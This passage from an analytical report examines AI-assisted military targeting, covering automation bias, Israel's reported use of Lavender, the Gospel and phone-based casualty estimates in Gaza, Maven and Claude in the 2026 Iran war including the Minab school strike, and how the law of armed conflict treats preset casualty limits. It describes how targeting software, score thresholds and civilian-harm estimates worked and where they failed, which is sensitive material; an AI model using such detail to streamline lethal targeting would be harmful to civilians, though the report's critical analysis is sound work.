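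The robot's opinions were random, and it had told participants that it could be wrong. When it disagreed, they still reversed 58.3 per cent of their identifications, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1 per cent to 53.8 per cent, close to chance. When it agreed, they became more confident, although its agreement carried no information. The task was closer to a memory test under pressure, and Holbrook and colleagues say they didn't design it to imitate real military procedures. Still, an officer who sees a name, a score and a short summary is also in a poor position to re-examine the target.

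The two experiments differ in too many ways for their results to show how much being able to check helps, but they suggest that the time allowed needs to match the task. Ten seconds may be enough to compare a wing with a diagram, but it is far too little to find out whether a man is a fighter, because the evidence isn't in the picture.

Over-reliance on AI also depends on who is using it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of research on AI explanations, found nine studies with evidence of over-reliance and four without. Several of the nine used online workers who had no knowledge of the task and no stake in the result. The other four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, and studies that did find over-reliance among such experts found much weaker effects. This is encouraging for trained targeting staff, although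 an expert in reading imagery may not understand how a program weighs phone records.

Some people defer to a machine before considering the evidence. In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, participants had to pick out a terrorist from several people. Nobody working alone chose the person labelled C, but 35 per cent did when the researchers said that an AI system had identified C. Participants said that such a system doesn't make mistakes. In Horowitz and Kahn's earlier survey, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), people with little general trust in AI paid less attention to whether the particular system had been well tested, which suggests how much prior attitudes matter.

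Reviewers can also lose their independence as they use the software. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased classifier kept making its mistakes after the researchers took it away, and even extended the bias to ambiguous cases. If this also happens in targeting, a reviewer who starts with independent judgement may come to use the software's criteria for identifying a fighter. Bringing in someone who hasn't seen the software's output would then be a better check than asking the same reviewer to try harder.

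Letting people overrule a machine doesn't always make a decision safer. According to Kahn and colleagues, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

### Is class approval control or delegation?

The Vincennes case is a good argument for deciding early, when officials have the time and advice that a crew under stress lacks. They can apply one standard everywhere, so a family's safety doesn't depend on which officer is on duty or how tired he is. They can also put the rule in writing, so an inspector can check the strike against it. On this view, the people who approved the class made the important decision, and Hegseth's assurance that humans decide can be true even if the final approval takes seconds.

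The need for speed strengthens the case for setting rules in advance. Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, told Lyngaas that AI was "exponentially increasing" the pace at which commanders and their staffs must make decisions. If the alternative is a colonel's hurried guess, a rule that lawyers examined beforehand may well protect more civilians. In Aghion and Tirole's model, too, a superior should simply forbid in advance the options that everyone knows to be bad.

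Deliberating over a rule in advance settles what the rule says, but not whether the man in a particular car fits it. Aghion and Tirole accept that some bad options become apparent only later, and they recommend a veto for those. Applying one rule consistently also means that a bad description of a fighter leads to the same mistake in every town. Without a record of the evidence that put each person in the class, an auditor can confirm that a rule existed but not that anyone followed it.

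The legal scholar Jessica Dorsey takes the other side. In *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), she challenges the common assumption that errors in decision-support software are tolerable because a human will correct them. She argues that recent conflicts have shown a risk of such software nominating and selecting targets, which may push people out of central parts of the process. She also sees casualty cutoffs as part of a longer trend towards turning legal and moral judgements into numbers, which fast software could take further. If one program finds the target, another estimates the harm and the estimate falls within a preset limit on acceptable harm, the officer who signs has nothing left to decide but becomes responsible for a judgement that nobody made.

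A defender of class approval can reply that commanders have always relied on other people to sort targets, and would probably do harm by second-guessing every photograph. Dorsey herself accepts that these tools can sometimes help prevent violations. If the software is more accurate than the officer, making the officer repeat its work could add mistakes or delay valid strikes. Commanders can instead exercise control by testing the software, setting its thresholds and suspending it when it performs badly.

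This is a good reply on identification, provided that someone actually tests the system under conditions like those of the war and has the power to stop it. It doesn't answer Dorsey's point about proportionality, because a program could identify every fighter correctly without settling whether killing a particular one is worth the lives of his neighbours.

How much control sign-off on each strike adds depends on how much the class description leaves undecided. For a ship's gun that may fire only at objects closing at missile speed, sign-off would add little except delay. But if the officer who signs has only the software's classification to show that a man is a fighter, that classification determines the decision, however carefully the lawyers wrote the rule.

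## What do Gaza and Iran show about sign-off when machines fill the classes?

In Gaza, the Israeli army combined a preset casualty limit with software that compared residents with known fighters. The army says a human still decided on each strike. The war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas, the armed group that ran Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel that killed about 1,200 people. Most of what the public knows about the rules for the bombing that followed comes from two press investigations, which relied heavily on anonymous soldiers. The army disputes much of what those soldiers said.

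### The orders of October 2023

The New York Times published the broader investigation in December 2024. Its reporters reviewed dozens of military documents and interviewed more than 100 soldiers and other sources, including over 25 involved in approving strikes, according to Ynet's *IDF changed rules of engagement shortly after October 7 attack, report claims*.

At 1 p.m. on 7 October, with the attackers still inside the country, Israel's high command authorised mid-ranking officers to strike thousands of targets and to risk up to 20 civilians in each attack. In earlier operations against Hamas, officers had approved most strikes only if they expected no civilian casualties. They sometimes accepted up to five, and rarely ten or more. The Times described four levels of risk, set at 0, 5, 10 and 20 civilians.

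The order also widened the class of targets to include low-ranking Hamas members. Intelligence officers told +972 Magazine for the other investigation, *‘Lavender’* (2024), that in previous wars the army had bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, from a list of a few dozen. In this war, they said, the army treated every member of Hamas's military wing, tens of thousands of people, as someone it could attack at home.

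The army used a program called the Gospel to suggest buildings as targets. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), the program's categories include tunnels, the family homes of suspected fighters and "power targets", which are civilian structures. Current and former intelligence analysts said the army attacked power targets so that shocked civilians would put pressure on Hamas.

A senior officer told the Times that Israel had believed its existence was at stake. It feared an invasion from Lebanon by the armed group Hezbollah and needed thousands of strikes in a short time, more than the senior command could approve one by one. These pressures are a serious reason for moving authority down to mid-ranking officers, but a weaker reason for accepting 20 civilian casualties to kill a junior fighter at home. One of +972's sources was surprised that the army would bomb a house to kill a soldier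 who mattered so little to the fighting.

Like the American cutoff, the limit of 20 mainly determined who made the decision. Senior officers still approved some attacks on Hamas leaders knowing that each could endanger more than 100 civilians. One of +972's sources said that the army accepted about 300 civilian deaths to kill the commander of Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade.

Two attacks on the same man show what the new rules changed. In 2014, before bombing the house of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior member of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, the army phoned his neighbours and gave a warning known as a "roof knock". The warnings let everybody get out, including al-Najjar. On 10 October 2023, the army bombed a house he was visiting without any warning, killing him and 20 members of his extended family, including a two-month-old baby.

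### The daily limit

Late on 8 October, a second order allowed the day's strikes to put no more than 500 civilians at risk in total. The command removed this cap two days later, and officers could then approve any number of strikes they considered lawful.

Michael Schmitt, a law professor at the US Military Academy, told the Times that mid-level officers might have understood the cap as a quota. An officer who hears that 500 is acceptable may stop looking for ways to endanger only 100. Israeli military sources said the cap was a precaution to limit the number of strikes. Both readings can be right, because a cap can keep some officers from exceeding it while making others, who would have stayed well below it, less careful.

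The cap would have been demanding if staff had kept honest totals. At 500 civilians a day, it allowed only 25 strikes at the full 20 civilians each. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December. At that pace, roughly 320 strikes a day, the cap allowed an average of about one and a half civilians per strike. Without it, an officer could keep approving strikes at 19 expected casualties each, and no one would ever have to consider the total.

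The conflict monitor Airwars documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, according to *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*. Together, those strikes killed at least 2,040 people. Strikes with a toll near or above the limit were therefore not isolated events, but the count can't show whether officers broke the limit, because the limit applied to the casualties they expected.

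From November, the army used fewer bombs to save munitions. It also tightened its rules, halving the number of civilians officers could endanger in low-priority strikes. The army confirmed to the Times that it had changed its rules after 7 October, and said its methods had consistently complied with the law. The reported change in the limits is the best-established part of the record because both sides accept that a change took place.

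### Estimating casualties from phones

An officer who must stay below 20 needs to know how many people are in the building. In earlier operations, the army had usually tracked the building itself. The Times found that it now often relied on a simple statistical model based mainly on mobile-phone activity across a wide area.

Journalists who visited a command centre in the Israeli city of Beersheba saw a map that divided Gaza into 620 blocks, coloured according to how many residents had left. Human Rights Watch later found what appeared to be data from this system in the source code of an Israeli military website, where the army had apparently published it by mistake. The data included population figures for each block that matched a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch thinks the army also used such data to project civilian harm, though it couldn't confirm this.

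The army hasn't published its formula, but these ingredients suggest something like this:

**People in the building = residents before the war × share of the area's phones still active there**

Take an invented four-storey building with 40 residents before the war. It stands in an area that had 1,700 phones, which is about the average if Gaza's 1.04 million subscriptions are spread evenly over 620 blocks. The network now detects 425 phones there, a quarter of the original number, so the estimate is ten people. The same estimate fits very different situations inside:

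| What has happened | Estimate | People inside |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the building's residents have stayed | 10 | 10 |
| A quarter have stayed, and 18 displaced relatives have joined them | 10 | 28 |
| The neighbours have left, but everyone in this building has stayed | 10 | 40 |
| Half of the area's people have stayed, but half of their phones have no power | 10 | 20 |
| Everyone in the building has left | 10 | 0 |

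The 18 relatives barely affect the estimate because the model spreads their phones over the whole area. If they bring eight phones, the area's total rises from 425 to 433 and the estimate from 10 to 10.2. With 28 or 40 people inside, the strike should go to a senior officer, but at an estimate of ten it stays with a mid-ranking one. Halving the limit to ten in November wouldn't have helped, because an estimate of ten is still within it.

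The model also overcounts, as the empty building shows. Its errors might cancel out across an area, but the people who die are in the crowded buildings. Displaced families go to relatives whose homes are still standing, so the buildings with the largest undercounts are likely to hold the most people.

Phone data also got worse as the war went on. Israel cut Gaza's power lines, the territory's only power station ran out of fuel, and bombing damaged the phone network. The model could not distinguish a family with a dead phone from a family that had left, so the estimates could fall precisely where people were trapped.

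The army told the Guardian that it used a variety of methods to make its estimates as accurate as possible in the circumstances. That may well be true of some strikes, but one of +972's sources, a senior officer the magazine calls B., said that in the first week "you didn't really count people" in each house, because nobody could tell whether they were at home.

### How Lavender marked people

Six intelligence officers told +972 that a program called Lavender sorted people into the class of fighters. It gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Officers chose a threshold, and anyone who scored above it was listed as a potential target. At its peak, the list held 37,000 people.

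Human Rights Watch believes the program uses *positive unlabelled learning*, a technique it explains using a 2023 lecture by an officer in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. Engineers give the program data on people the army already suspects and on a much larger group whose status nobody has confirmed. The program finds traits the suspects share, then looks for them in everyone else.

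In a 2021 book, the unit's commander had suggested some signs that a person might be a militant, such as belonging to a chat group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often. These signs may have been useful in peacetime, but bombing forces hundreds of thousands of civilians to move, and many of them lose or swap their phones. A program trained before the war could easily misclassify these civilians as militants because of these changes.

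Lavender's training data was also loosely labelled. A source who had worked with the team that trained the program said the data counted some employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, including civil defence workers, as Hamas operatives. Training on those labels would have led the program to flag people who communicate as rescue workers do.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and concluded that it was right about 90 per cent of the time. The army then approved general use of Lavender's lists. If the 90 per cent figure is correct, a list of 37,000 people would contain about 3,700 mistakes.

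The sample was large enough, since even 300 cases would give a margin of error of only three or four percentage points. But according to +972, the staff checked for affiliation with Hamas, and a police officer or clerk can be affiliated with Hamas without being a fighter. A list could therefore be 90 per cent right about affiliation and much less accurate about who was a lawful target.

The result also applied only to the threshold in use at the time. B. said that on days when targets ran short, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that a broader definition brought in civil defence staff and police. Suppose 20,000 people score above the original threshold and 90 per cent of them are fighters, but only 70 per cent of the next 17,000 are. The longer list then contains 7,100 mistakes, or 19 per cent, instead of the 3,700 expected at the original 10 per cent error rate. The officer who lowered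 the threshold would have made a bigger decision than anyone who signed off on a single name.

### Twenty seconds for each name

+972's sources described one human check on suspected junior fighters before the casualty estimate. Someone confirmed that the target was a man, usually by listening to a voice, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, checked dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human".

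This check added new information, but only enough to catch one kind of mistake, marking a woman as a fighter. If 100 of every 1,000 marked people are not fighters and 20 of those 100 are women, the check stops 20 wrong strikes and leaves 80, which lowers the error rate from 10 per cent to about 8 per cent.

The check could not catch what B. called the most common error, when a fighter had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. The program has scored the phone's records, the officer hears a male voice on it, and a tracking program called "Where's Daddy?" sends an alert when the phone enters a family home. All three steps rely on the same phone, so none of them reveals that another man has it, and the army bombs the wrong man's house.

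Two of the sources defended this way of working. One said checking names was worth an officer's time only for senior commanders. B. trusted a statistical method more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago", and said the machine "did it coldly". He has a point that grief and anger don't affect a score based on phone records. But the same officers described shouting superiors who demanded more targets, and that pressure affected where they set the threshold.

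Strictly speaking, there was also time to check the names. Spending ten minutes on each of the 37,000 would take about 6,200 hours, or eight working days for 100 analysts. Ten minutes is too short to establish that a man is a fighter, but it might be enough to check whether the voice on the phone belongs to the man on the list.

The sources disagree about how long this went on. +972 dates the general approval of Lavender's lists to about two weeks into the war, but one officer said that the mass bombing of junior fighters took place only in the first week or two. Another said that the army began tracking everyone on the list a few weeks later, when its ground forces entered Gaza. The figure of 37,000 is the number of people marked, and nobody has published how many of them the army attacked. Human Rights Watch also could not document when and where the army used these tools.

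### What the army says

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. In an article on its data tools, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls Lavender a database for organising and cross-referencing existing intelligence about members of armed groups. It says an analyst must identify each target and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. A commander then decides whether to strike, after individually assessing the military advantage and the expected civilian harm. The IDF says its procedures don't allow strikes "on a category basis".

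Both accounts could be accurate, because most of these statements describe what the rules require, while +972's sources described what people did. A requirement for an independent examination doesn't set a minimum time for it, so an officer who listens to a voice for 20 seconds could record that he has carried one out.

The IDF told the Guardian that it had no AI system that identified terrorist operatives or tried to predict whether someone was one. This is harder to reconcile with the 2023 lecture, in which the Unit 8200 officer described a tool "for finding new terrorists" and said his team ranked the results and set the threshold. The lecture may have been about a tool other than Lavender, since Human Rights Watch says only that it was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. The officer also stressed that people made the final decisions.

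The army doesn't seem to deny the scale. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that army spokespeople have spoken openly of using digital technology to produce targets in large numbers. According to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, sources told the Guardian that before the war several people would discuss an individual target and a legal adviser would sign it off. The army would have needed many more analysts and lawyers to review tens of thousands of junior fighters in the same way.

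### Did sign-off add control in Gaza?

The Times reported something between these two versions. It found that the checks on targets varied from unit to unit. According to Ynet's summary, some officers became much less strict after the shock of 7 October, while some commanders worked hard to keep to the rules. The four conditions for real control give a different answer for each account:

| Condition | +972's sources, on junior fighters | The IDF | The Times |
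|---|---|---|---|
| Independent information | Only the sex of the person on the phone | The analyst examines the basis for each suggestion | Varied by unit; some databases were out of date |
| Time to use it | About 20 seconds | No figure | Some strikes came within hours of identification |
| Power to refuse | Staff treated a mark almost as an order | Analyst, intelligence officer and commander each decide | Mid-ranking officers had wide discretion |
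| Refusals that track errors | None published | None published | Few thorough investigations after strikes |

If +972's sources are right, this was hidden delegation, because the person who signed had little information, almost no time and a superior who wanted more targets. If the IDF's account matches practice, sign-off meets the first and third conditions and could have added a good deal of control. Even then, much would depend on which sources the analyst checked. The IDF says that an analyst examines the sources behind a suggestion from the Gospel, and further sources "to the extent" they are relevant. An analyst who only rereads the original sources can find a careless inference but cannot tell whether a report is false.

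The Times version is the most plausible of the three, because it draws on documents and many more witnesses, and because an army of that size rarely follows one practice everywhere. It also counts against the view that class approval is control exercised early, since that view relies on one standard applying everywhere. In Gaza, every unit had the same casualty limit, but some took more care than others in deciding who counted as a fighter.

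Still, +972's evidence suggests that the limit on civilian deaths restrained officers more than the signature did. B. said that after the first week the army cut the permitted number of civilian deaths from 15 to five, which "made it really difficult for us to attack", because officers couldn't bomb a house with the whole family at home. Later the army raised the number again. Officers signed in the same way throughout, but the army's advance decisions about the limit changed the number of strikes.

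The army could settle part of the dispute without revealing any names by publishing how often its analysts rejected people Lavender had marked, why, and how long they took to decide. If they rejected, say, one in ten, and later intelligence showed that most of those rejected were civilians, the claim that analysts merely rubber-stamped Lavender's output would look weak for the units concerned.

The reported order of 7 October clearly approved targets by class. It let officers of a certain rank attack any target of certain types as long as estimated civilian harm stayed within a fixed numerical limit. One source said that nobody weighed the individual case against that limit, but the IDF insists that someone always did. Whether a fixed limit can ever satisfy the rule of proportionality is a separate legal question.

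### Maven and Claude in the Iran war

The United States began its war with Iran on 28 February 2026 and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Before the attack, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used the Maven Smart System to prepare its target lists. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites people involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, who said that work that had once taken staff members hours took several minutes.

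Maven included Anthropic's Claude. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that the model suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The military struck a similar number, but that doesn't show that they were the same targets or that officers accepted every suggestion. No public evidence shows that Claude proposed any particular site.

The published accounts of the Iran campaign describe a list of individual sites, each assessed in several stages. None describes an approval by class. Officials gave priority to one category, the naval arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, so a site with that label in the database was more likely to reach the list, but a commander still had to approve it.

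### The school in Minab

One such site was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, whose building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. According to Just Security, between 2013 and 2016 the building was fenced off from the base, painted in bright colours and given playgrounds. The US Defense Intelligence Agency still listed it as a military target. On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit it.

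Reported death tolls differ. The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Minab's prosecutor said in April that 156 people had died, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, according to DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*. A congressional letter released by Rep. Crow's office (2026) uses a reported figure of 175, including 120 children. Early Iranian state media reports were higher, with at least 168 children and 14 teachers, as CNN noted in KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. The prosecutor's count is the most detailed, and it came after rescuers had had weeks to identify the dead.

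The Pentagon has not published its findings or publicly accepted responsibility. Officials told reporters that its report had been nearly complete for months. In mid-October 2026, advisers to Hegseth were telling Pentagon staff that the department would hold it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said only that the investigation was continuing. The account below therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to shift the blame.

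They blamed old intelligence, a rushed schedule, too much reliance on AI and deep cuts to the staff who work on civilian harm. In 2019 an analyst had noticed the changes at the site and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main target database. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information, but Palantir said that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

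CNN's sources gave a different account, summarised in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did carry warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if the warnings appeared in one system while staff were looking at another.

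How we judge the sign-off depends on what the commander saw. If he saw only an entry for a naval facility, with no sign that it was out of date, he lacked the information to refuse. If he went ahead despite a warning that the entry was years old, he had the information and the power to stop the strike but used them badly. Better software would help with the first problem but not much with the second.

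Stale data is particularly hard for a reviewer to catch because the documents are all consistent. The database labels the building as military, the coordinates match the label, and an old photograph shows a base. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, according to The Decoder, although the American estimation method of 2015 called for images no more than 90 days old in most cases. The error also carries into the casualty estimate. A lawyer could check each step, find that it complied with the rules, and approve an attack on a school.

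A recent image would have offered a way to check the target without relying on the database. Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The US military also has an optional procedure, target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target. One former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip it on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command used it.

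Unlike a Patriot crew, the United States could have made time to check the school, because the school wasn't going to move and the United States chose when to start the war. If looking at a recent image takes ten minutes, 21 people could check 1,000 fixed sites in one eight-hour shift. But Central Command had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and officials said nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site.

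## Does the law allow judgement by class of target?

Israel and the United States both say their strikes comply with the law of armed conflict. The main rules on targeting are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Its targeting articles don't mention preset casualty limits, so lawyers have to work out whether class approvals fit rules written about "attacks".

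### What the rules require

More than 170 states have joined the treaty, but the United States, Israel and Iran have not. Those three are still bound by *customary law*, the rules that states generally follow and accept as obligatory.

| Article | What it requires | Does it bind states outside the treaty? |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt | Disputed |
| 51 | Don't attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated | Yes |
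| 57(2) | Do everything feasible to verify the target, take feasible precautions to minimise civilian harm, and cancel if the attack turns out to be unlawful | Yes, by general agreement |
| 57(3) | When several targets offer a similar advantage, choose the one least dangerous to civilians | The United States has denied it |

Most of these judgements on custom come from *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019), by Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss. Schmitt is the law professor who warned that Israeli officers might read the daily casualty cap as a quota, and Schauss was a US Army lawyer. Sassòli and Quintin (2014) write in *Active and Passive Precautions in Air and Missile Warfare* that the duties in Article 57 apply to wars against armed groups as well as wars between states.

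Article 50 doesn't specify how much doubt requires an attacker to presume that a person is a civilian. Britain holds that only "substantial doubt" counts, and that the rule doesn't override a commander's duty to protect his troops. A group of experts convened at Harvard set the threshold at the amount of doubt that would make a reasonable attacker hold back. The American manual that Schmitt and Schauss examined denied that the presumption was customary law, which they believe was a mistake, but it did forbid attacks based on mere speculation. The Pentagon moved closer to the treaty in 2023, when it told commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

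Under all these positions, how much doubt is acceptable depends on the circumstances. The ICRC's guidance, which Schmitt and Schauss quote, lists the available intelligence, the urgency and the harm a mistake would cause. A senior officer can set a minimum standard of evidence for a whole class of targets, but can't know in advance how urgent a particular strike will be or who else will be there.

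### Who decides upon an attack?

Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify targets, minimise harm and refrain from excessive attacks. An officer who lets subordinates bomb any junior fighter at home, with up to 20 civilians at risk, has clearly made a decision, but it is less clear whether this counts as deciding upon an attack.

The treaty defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". When the officer approves the class, no violence has happened and nobody has identified a particular house, so he has no specific target to verify. This suggests that the duties fall on whoever later chooses the house and orders the strike.

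But the treaty also covers people who plan, and lawyers disagree about which ranks this includes. Sassòli and Quintin compare several answers. Frits Kalshoven and Liesbeth Zegveld say that in a major operation, the people who plan or decide are the commanding general and his staff. Stefan Oeter argues that officers up to company commander don't normally see enough of the military situation to judge legality. William Boothby includes nearly everyone, from the person who approves the plan to the person who fires the weapon. The test in the British manual is whether a person has discretion over how to carry out the attack, though people who merely follow orders must still cancel if the strike turns out to be disproportionate.

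Sassòli and Quintin argue that the duty to take precautions falls on whoever has the practical possibility of taking them, and especially on whoever knows the risks. They reject any test based on rank. In this report's terms, the legal duty follows real authority, regardless of who holds formal authority under the regulations. Sassòli and Quintin add that the less the people carrying out an attack can verify, the more its planners must verify.

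On this reading, Article 57 still binds the officer who approves a class of targets, even when somebody else chooses the house. He can't check the house, but he can require two independent sources, forbid strikes at night when families are home, or insist on testing the software. The officer who signs off on the strike must take the precautions that require knowledge of the particular case.

Oeter's point about junior officers shows a problem with dividing the decision at all, because the person who best understands the military advantage is often not the one who best understands the civilian harm. A general may know that killing a certain commander would stall an offensive, while the officer reviewing the strike knows that a family has moved into the commander's basement. The general can convey his view of the advantage by setting a casualty limit. But if he sets the same limit for every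 fighter, the reviewing officer learns almost nothing about the military advantage of killing this particular one.

### How large can one attack be?

A government might argue that the whole campaign is one attack, so officials can do the weighing once, at the top. American doctrine offers some support. The Lieber Institute's *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality* (2025), from a law-of-war centre at West Point, explains that a commander may judge the advantage of an attack as a whole and "in the full context of the war strategy". Its example is a set of simultaneous air strikes on an enemy's communications. Destroying one relay station may achieve little, but destroying all the stations at once could leave the enemy unable to coordinate.

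It is harder to treat months of strikes on separate homes as one attack. Article 51 requires an attack to be directed at a specific military objective, and it prohibits bombardment that treats clearly separate targets in a town as a single one. The expected military advantage must also be concrete and direct. Michael Bothe, Karl Josef Partsch and Waldemar Solf, who took part in the treaty conference, wrote that this excludes a remote advantage at some unknown future time. The eventual defeat of Hamas would therefore be hard to count as the advantage when weighing the deaths in one house.

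A government that counts the military advantage of a whole campaign should also count its total civilian harm. A thousand strikes with 18 expected civilian casualties each would mean 18,000 expected casualties. An official could try to weigh that total against the campaign's aims, which an officer reviewing one house at a time can't do.

### Can a preset number satisfy the rule?

One view is that a preset limit is lawful as long as somebody still weighs the proportionality of each strike below it. The limit is then a policy about which rank can approve a strike, and officers apply the law separately. Schmitt and Schauss supply much of the legal basis for this view. They describe American collateral damage estimates as a way of setting the level of approval, and "not strictly a tool for assessing proportionality". Proportionality has to be weighed case by case. The Israeli army says it works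 this way, with a commander assessing each strike individually.

Dorsey doubts that the two steps stay separate. She says a strike below the cutoff may go ahead without further steps to ensure that it is legal, so a fixed benchmark replaces a judgement that depends on context. She also warns of *anchoring*, in which the first number people see pulls their later judgement towards it. A commander who learns that 20 deaths are permitted and that the software estimates 12 may feel that there are eight lives to spare, and may stick to the estimate even after new information arrives. She argues that commanders who keep following such outputs may eventually lose the skill of weighing a strike for themselves.

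Much of this disagreement is about what officers do. Schmitt and Schauss could accept that it is unlawful for officers to treat a number as the whole test. Dorsey's criticism would be much weaker against a staff that often refused strikes well below the limit. The American rules required a separate proportionality judgement, while one of +972's sources said that in practice nobody made one.

Dorsey also objects that nobody can determine proportionality in advance with absolute numbers, a problem that better practice wouldn't remove. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, a reference work on the laws of war, similarly notes that the law provides no ready-made table for the calculation. A casualty limit also leaves out some of the harm that the proportionality rule covers, such as damage to homes. If two strikes each put five people at risk but one also cuts off a hospital's electricity,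 that strike does much more harm.

Lawyers disagree on how to calculate expected civilian harm. Suppose analysts think there is a one-in-five chance that 100 people are sheltering in a basement, and that otherwise it is empty. Schmitt and Schauss would multiply the harm by its probability, which gives 20. The Harvard experts counted only harm that is more likely than not, which gives zero. Most of the experts who worked on the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study of the law on cyber operations, rejected discounting by probability. They would count all 100 if the attacker reasonably expected people to be there, and none if the possibility was speculative. If a mid-ranking officer could approve strikes with an expected harm of up to 20 people, he could approve this one under the first two methods but might have to refer it to a general under the third.

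A further view is that judging the class is enough for some kinds of target. The legal scholar Geoffrey Corn comes close to it in a proposal that Schmitt and Schauss describe. He borrows standards of evidence from American constitutional law on searches and sets one for each category:

- Enemy soldiers and military equipment need only reasonable suspicion.
- Objects that normally have a civilian use need probable cause, a higher standard.
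- Civilians taking part in the fighting need a preponderance of evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not.
- Unconventional targets away from active fighting need something like clear and convincing proof.

Corn's approach could justify firing back, in a conventional battle, at a gun that radar has located but nobody has seen. But his tiers concern certainty about the target, not the number of civilians who may die, so they don't show that anyone can settle proportionality by category. The ICRC goes further on proportionality in its position on autonomous weapons, where it accepts that a commander can sometimes judge beforehand that every possible strike would be lawful.

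That condition is demanding because of the word "every". A rule that replaces the weighing of individual strikes has to give a lawful answer even when the target is the least valuable in the class and the expected civilian harm is the most the rule allows. A rule for a ship's gun firing at missiles over empty sea can meet that condition, because there is almost no civilian harm to weigh. A rule for bombing fighters in their homes could meet it only with a very low limit on civilian harm.

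An attacker must minimise civilian harm even when the expected number of deaths is lawful. Suppose a strike at midnight would probably kill ten civilians, and a strike on the same man's car the next morning would kill one. Even if ten deaths wouldn't be excessive, Article 57 requires the attacker to wait if that is feasible. An officer who checks only whether ten is below 20 hasn't considered whether waiting would kill fewer civilians.

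### The same limit for a commander and a lookout

The same limit of 20 can produce very different results for two targets. In this invented case, a brigade commander and a lookout who reports troop movements are in similar houses, each with 18 expected civilian casualties. Suppose both men are members of the armed group and lawful targets. (A civilian who only sometimes kept watch would be targetable only while taking a direct part in the fighting, so bombing him at home would usually be unlawful whatever the limit.)

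Schmitt and Schauss express the comparison as a formula. An attack is unlawful if:

**the sum of (value of each civilian or object × probability of harm) is excessive relative to (value of the desired effect × probability of achieving it)**

The probability of achieving the effect is the chance that the identification is right, times the chance that the bomb kills the target, times how closely his death is tied to the effect. Schmitt and Schauss mean the formula as an aid to thought and warn against applying it mechanically. Invented numbers still show what a uniform limit hides:

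| | Commander | Lookout |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the effect sought | 100 | 2 |
| Chance that the identification is right | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that the bomb kills him | 80% | 80% |
| Link between his death and the effect | 70% | 50% |
| Expected military advantage | 50.4 | 0.72 |
| Expected civilian casualties | 18 | 18 |
| Casualties per unit of advantage | 0.36 | 25 |
| Within the limit of 20? | Yes | Yes |

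The strike on the lookout causes about 70 times as many casualties for each unit of military advantage as the strike on the enemy commander. That comparison depends on how much more the enemy commander matters than the lookout, not on the value of a civilian life. The law sets no maximum ratio, and "excessive" means a significant imbalance. Even so, it is hard to see how a reasonable commander could accept 18 casualties to remove a lookout whom the enemy can replace the next day.

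Separate limits for commanders and lookouts would help, but Schmitt and Schauss also reject a "set value" based on the type of target. If a commander has a capable deputy ready to take over, the chance that his death produces the effect might be 10 per cent instead of 70. A strike on him would then cause 2.5 casualties per unit of advantage, seven times as many as before. The Lieber Institute article makes a similar point with an enemy tank beside civilian homes. Destroying the tank may justify considerable harm if it is pinning down an attacking battalion of about 1,000 troops. It may not justify that harm if the battalion is dug in around a town and the tank is approaching.

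The limit would be defensible for both targets if the reviewing officer could refuse the lookout strike at 18, and did. If he only checks that 18 is below 20, the case supports Dorsey. A judgement for the whole class would be enough for lookouts only if the limit were at or near zero, because almost nothing would then be left to weigh.

The two men also differ in how much doubt about their identity is acceptable. Schmitt and Schauss think a more valuable target can justify more uncertainty, and they use another formula for this:

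**value of the effect × probability of achieving it > harm from a mistaken attack × probability of that harm**

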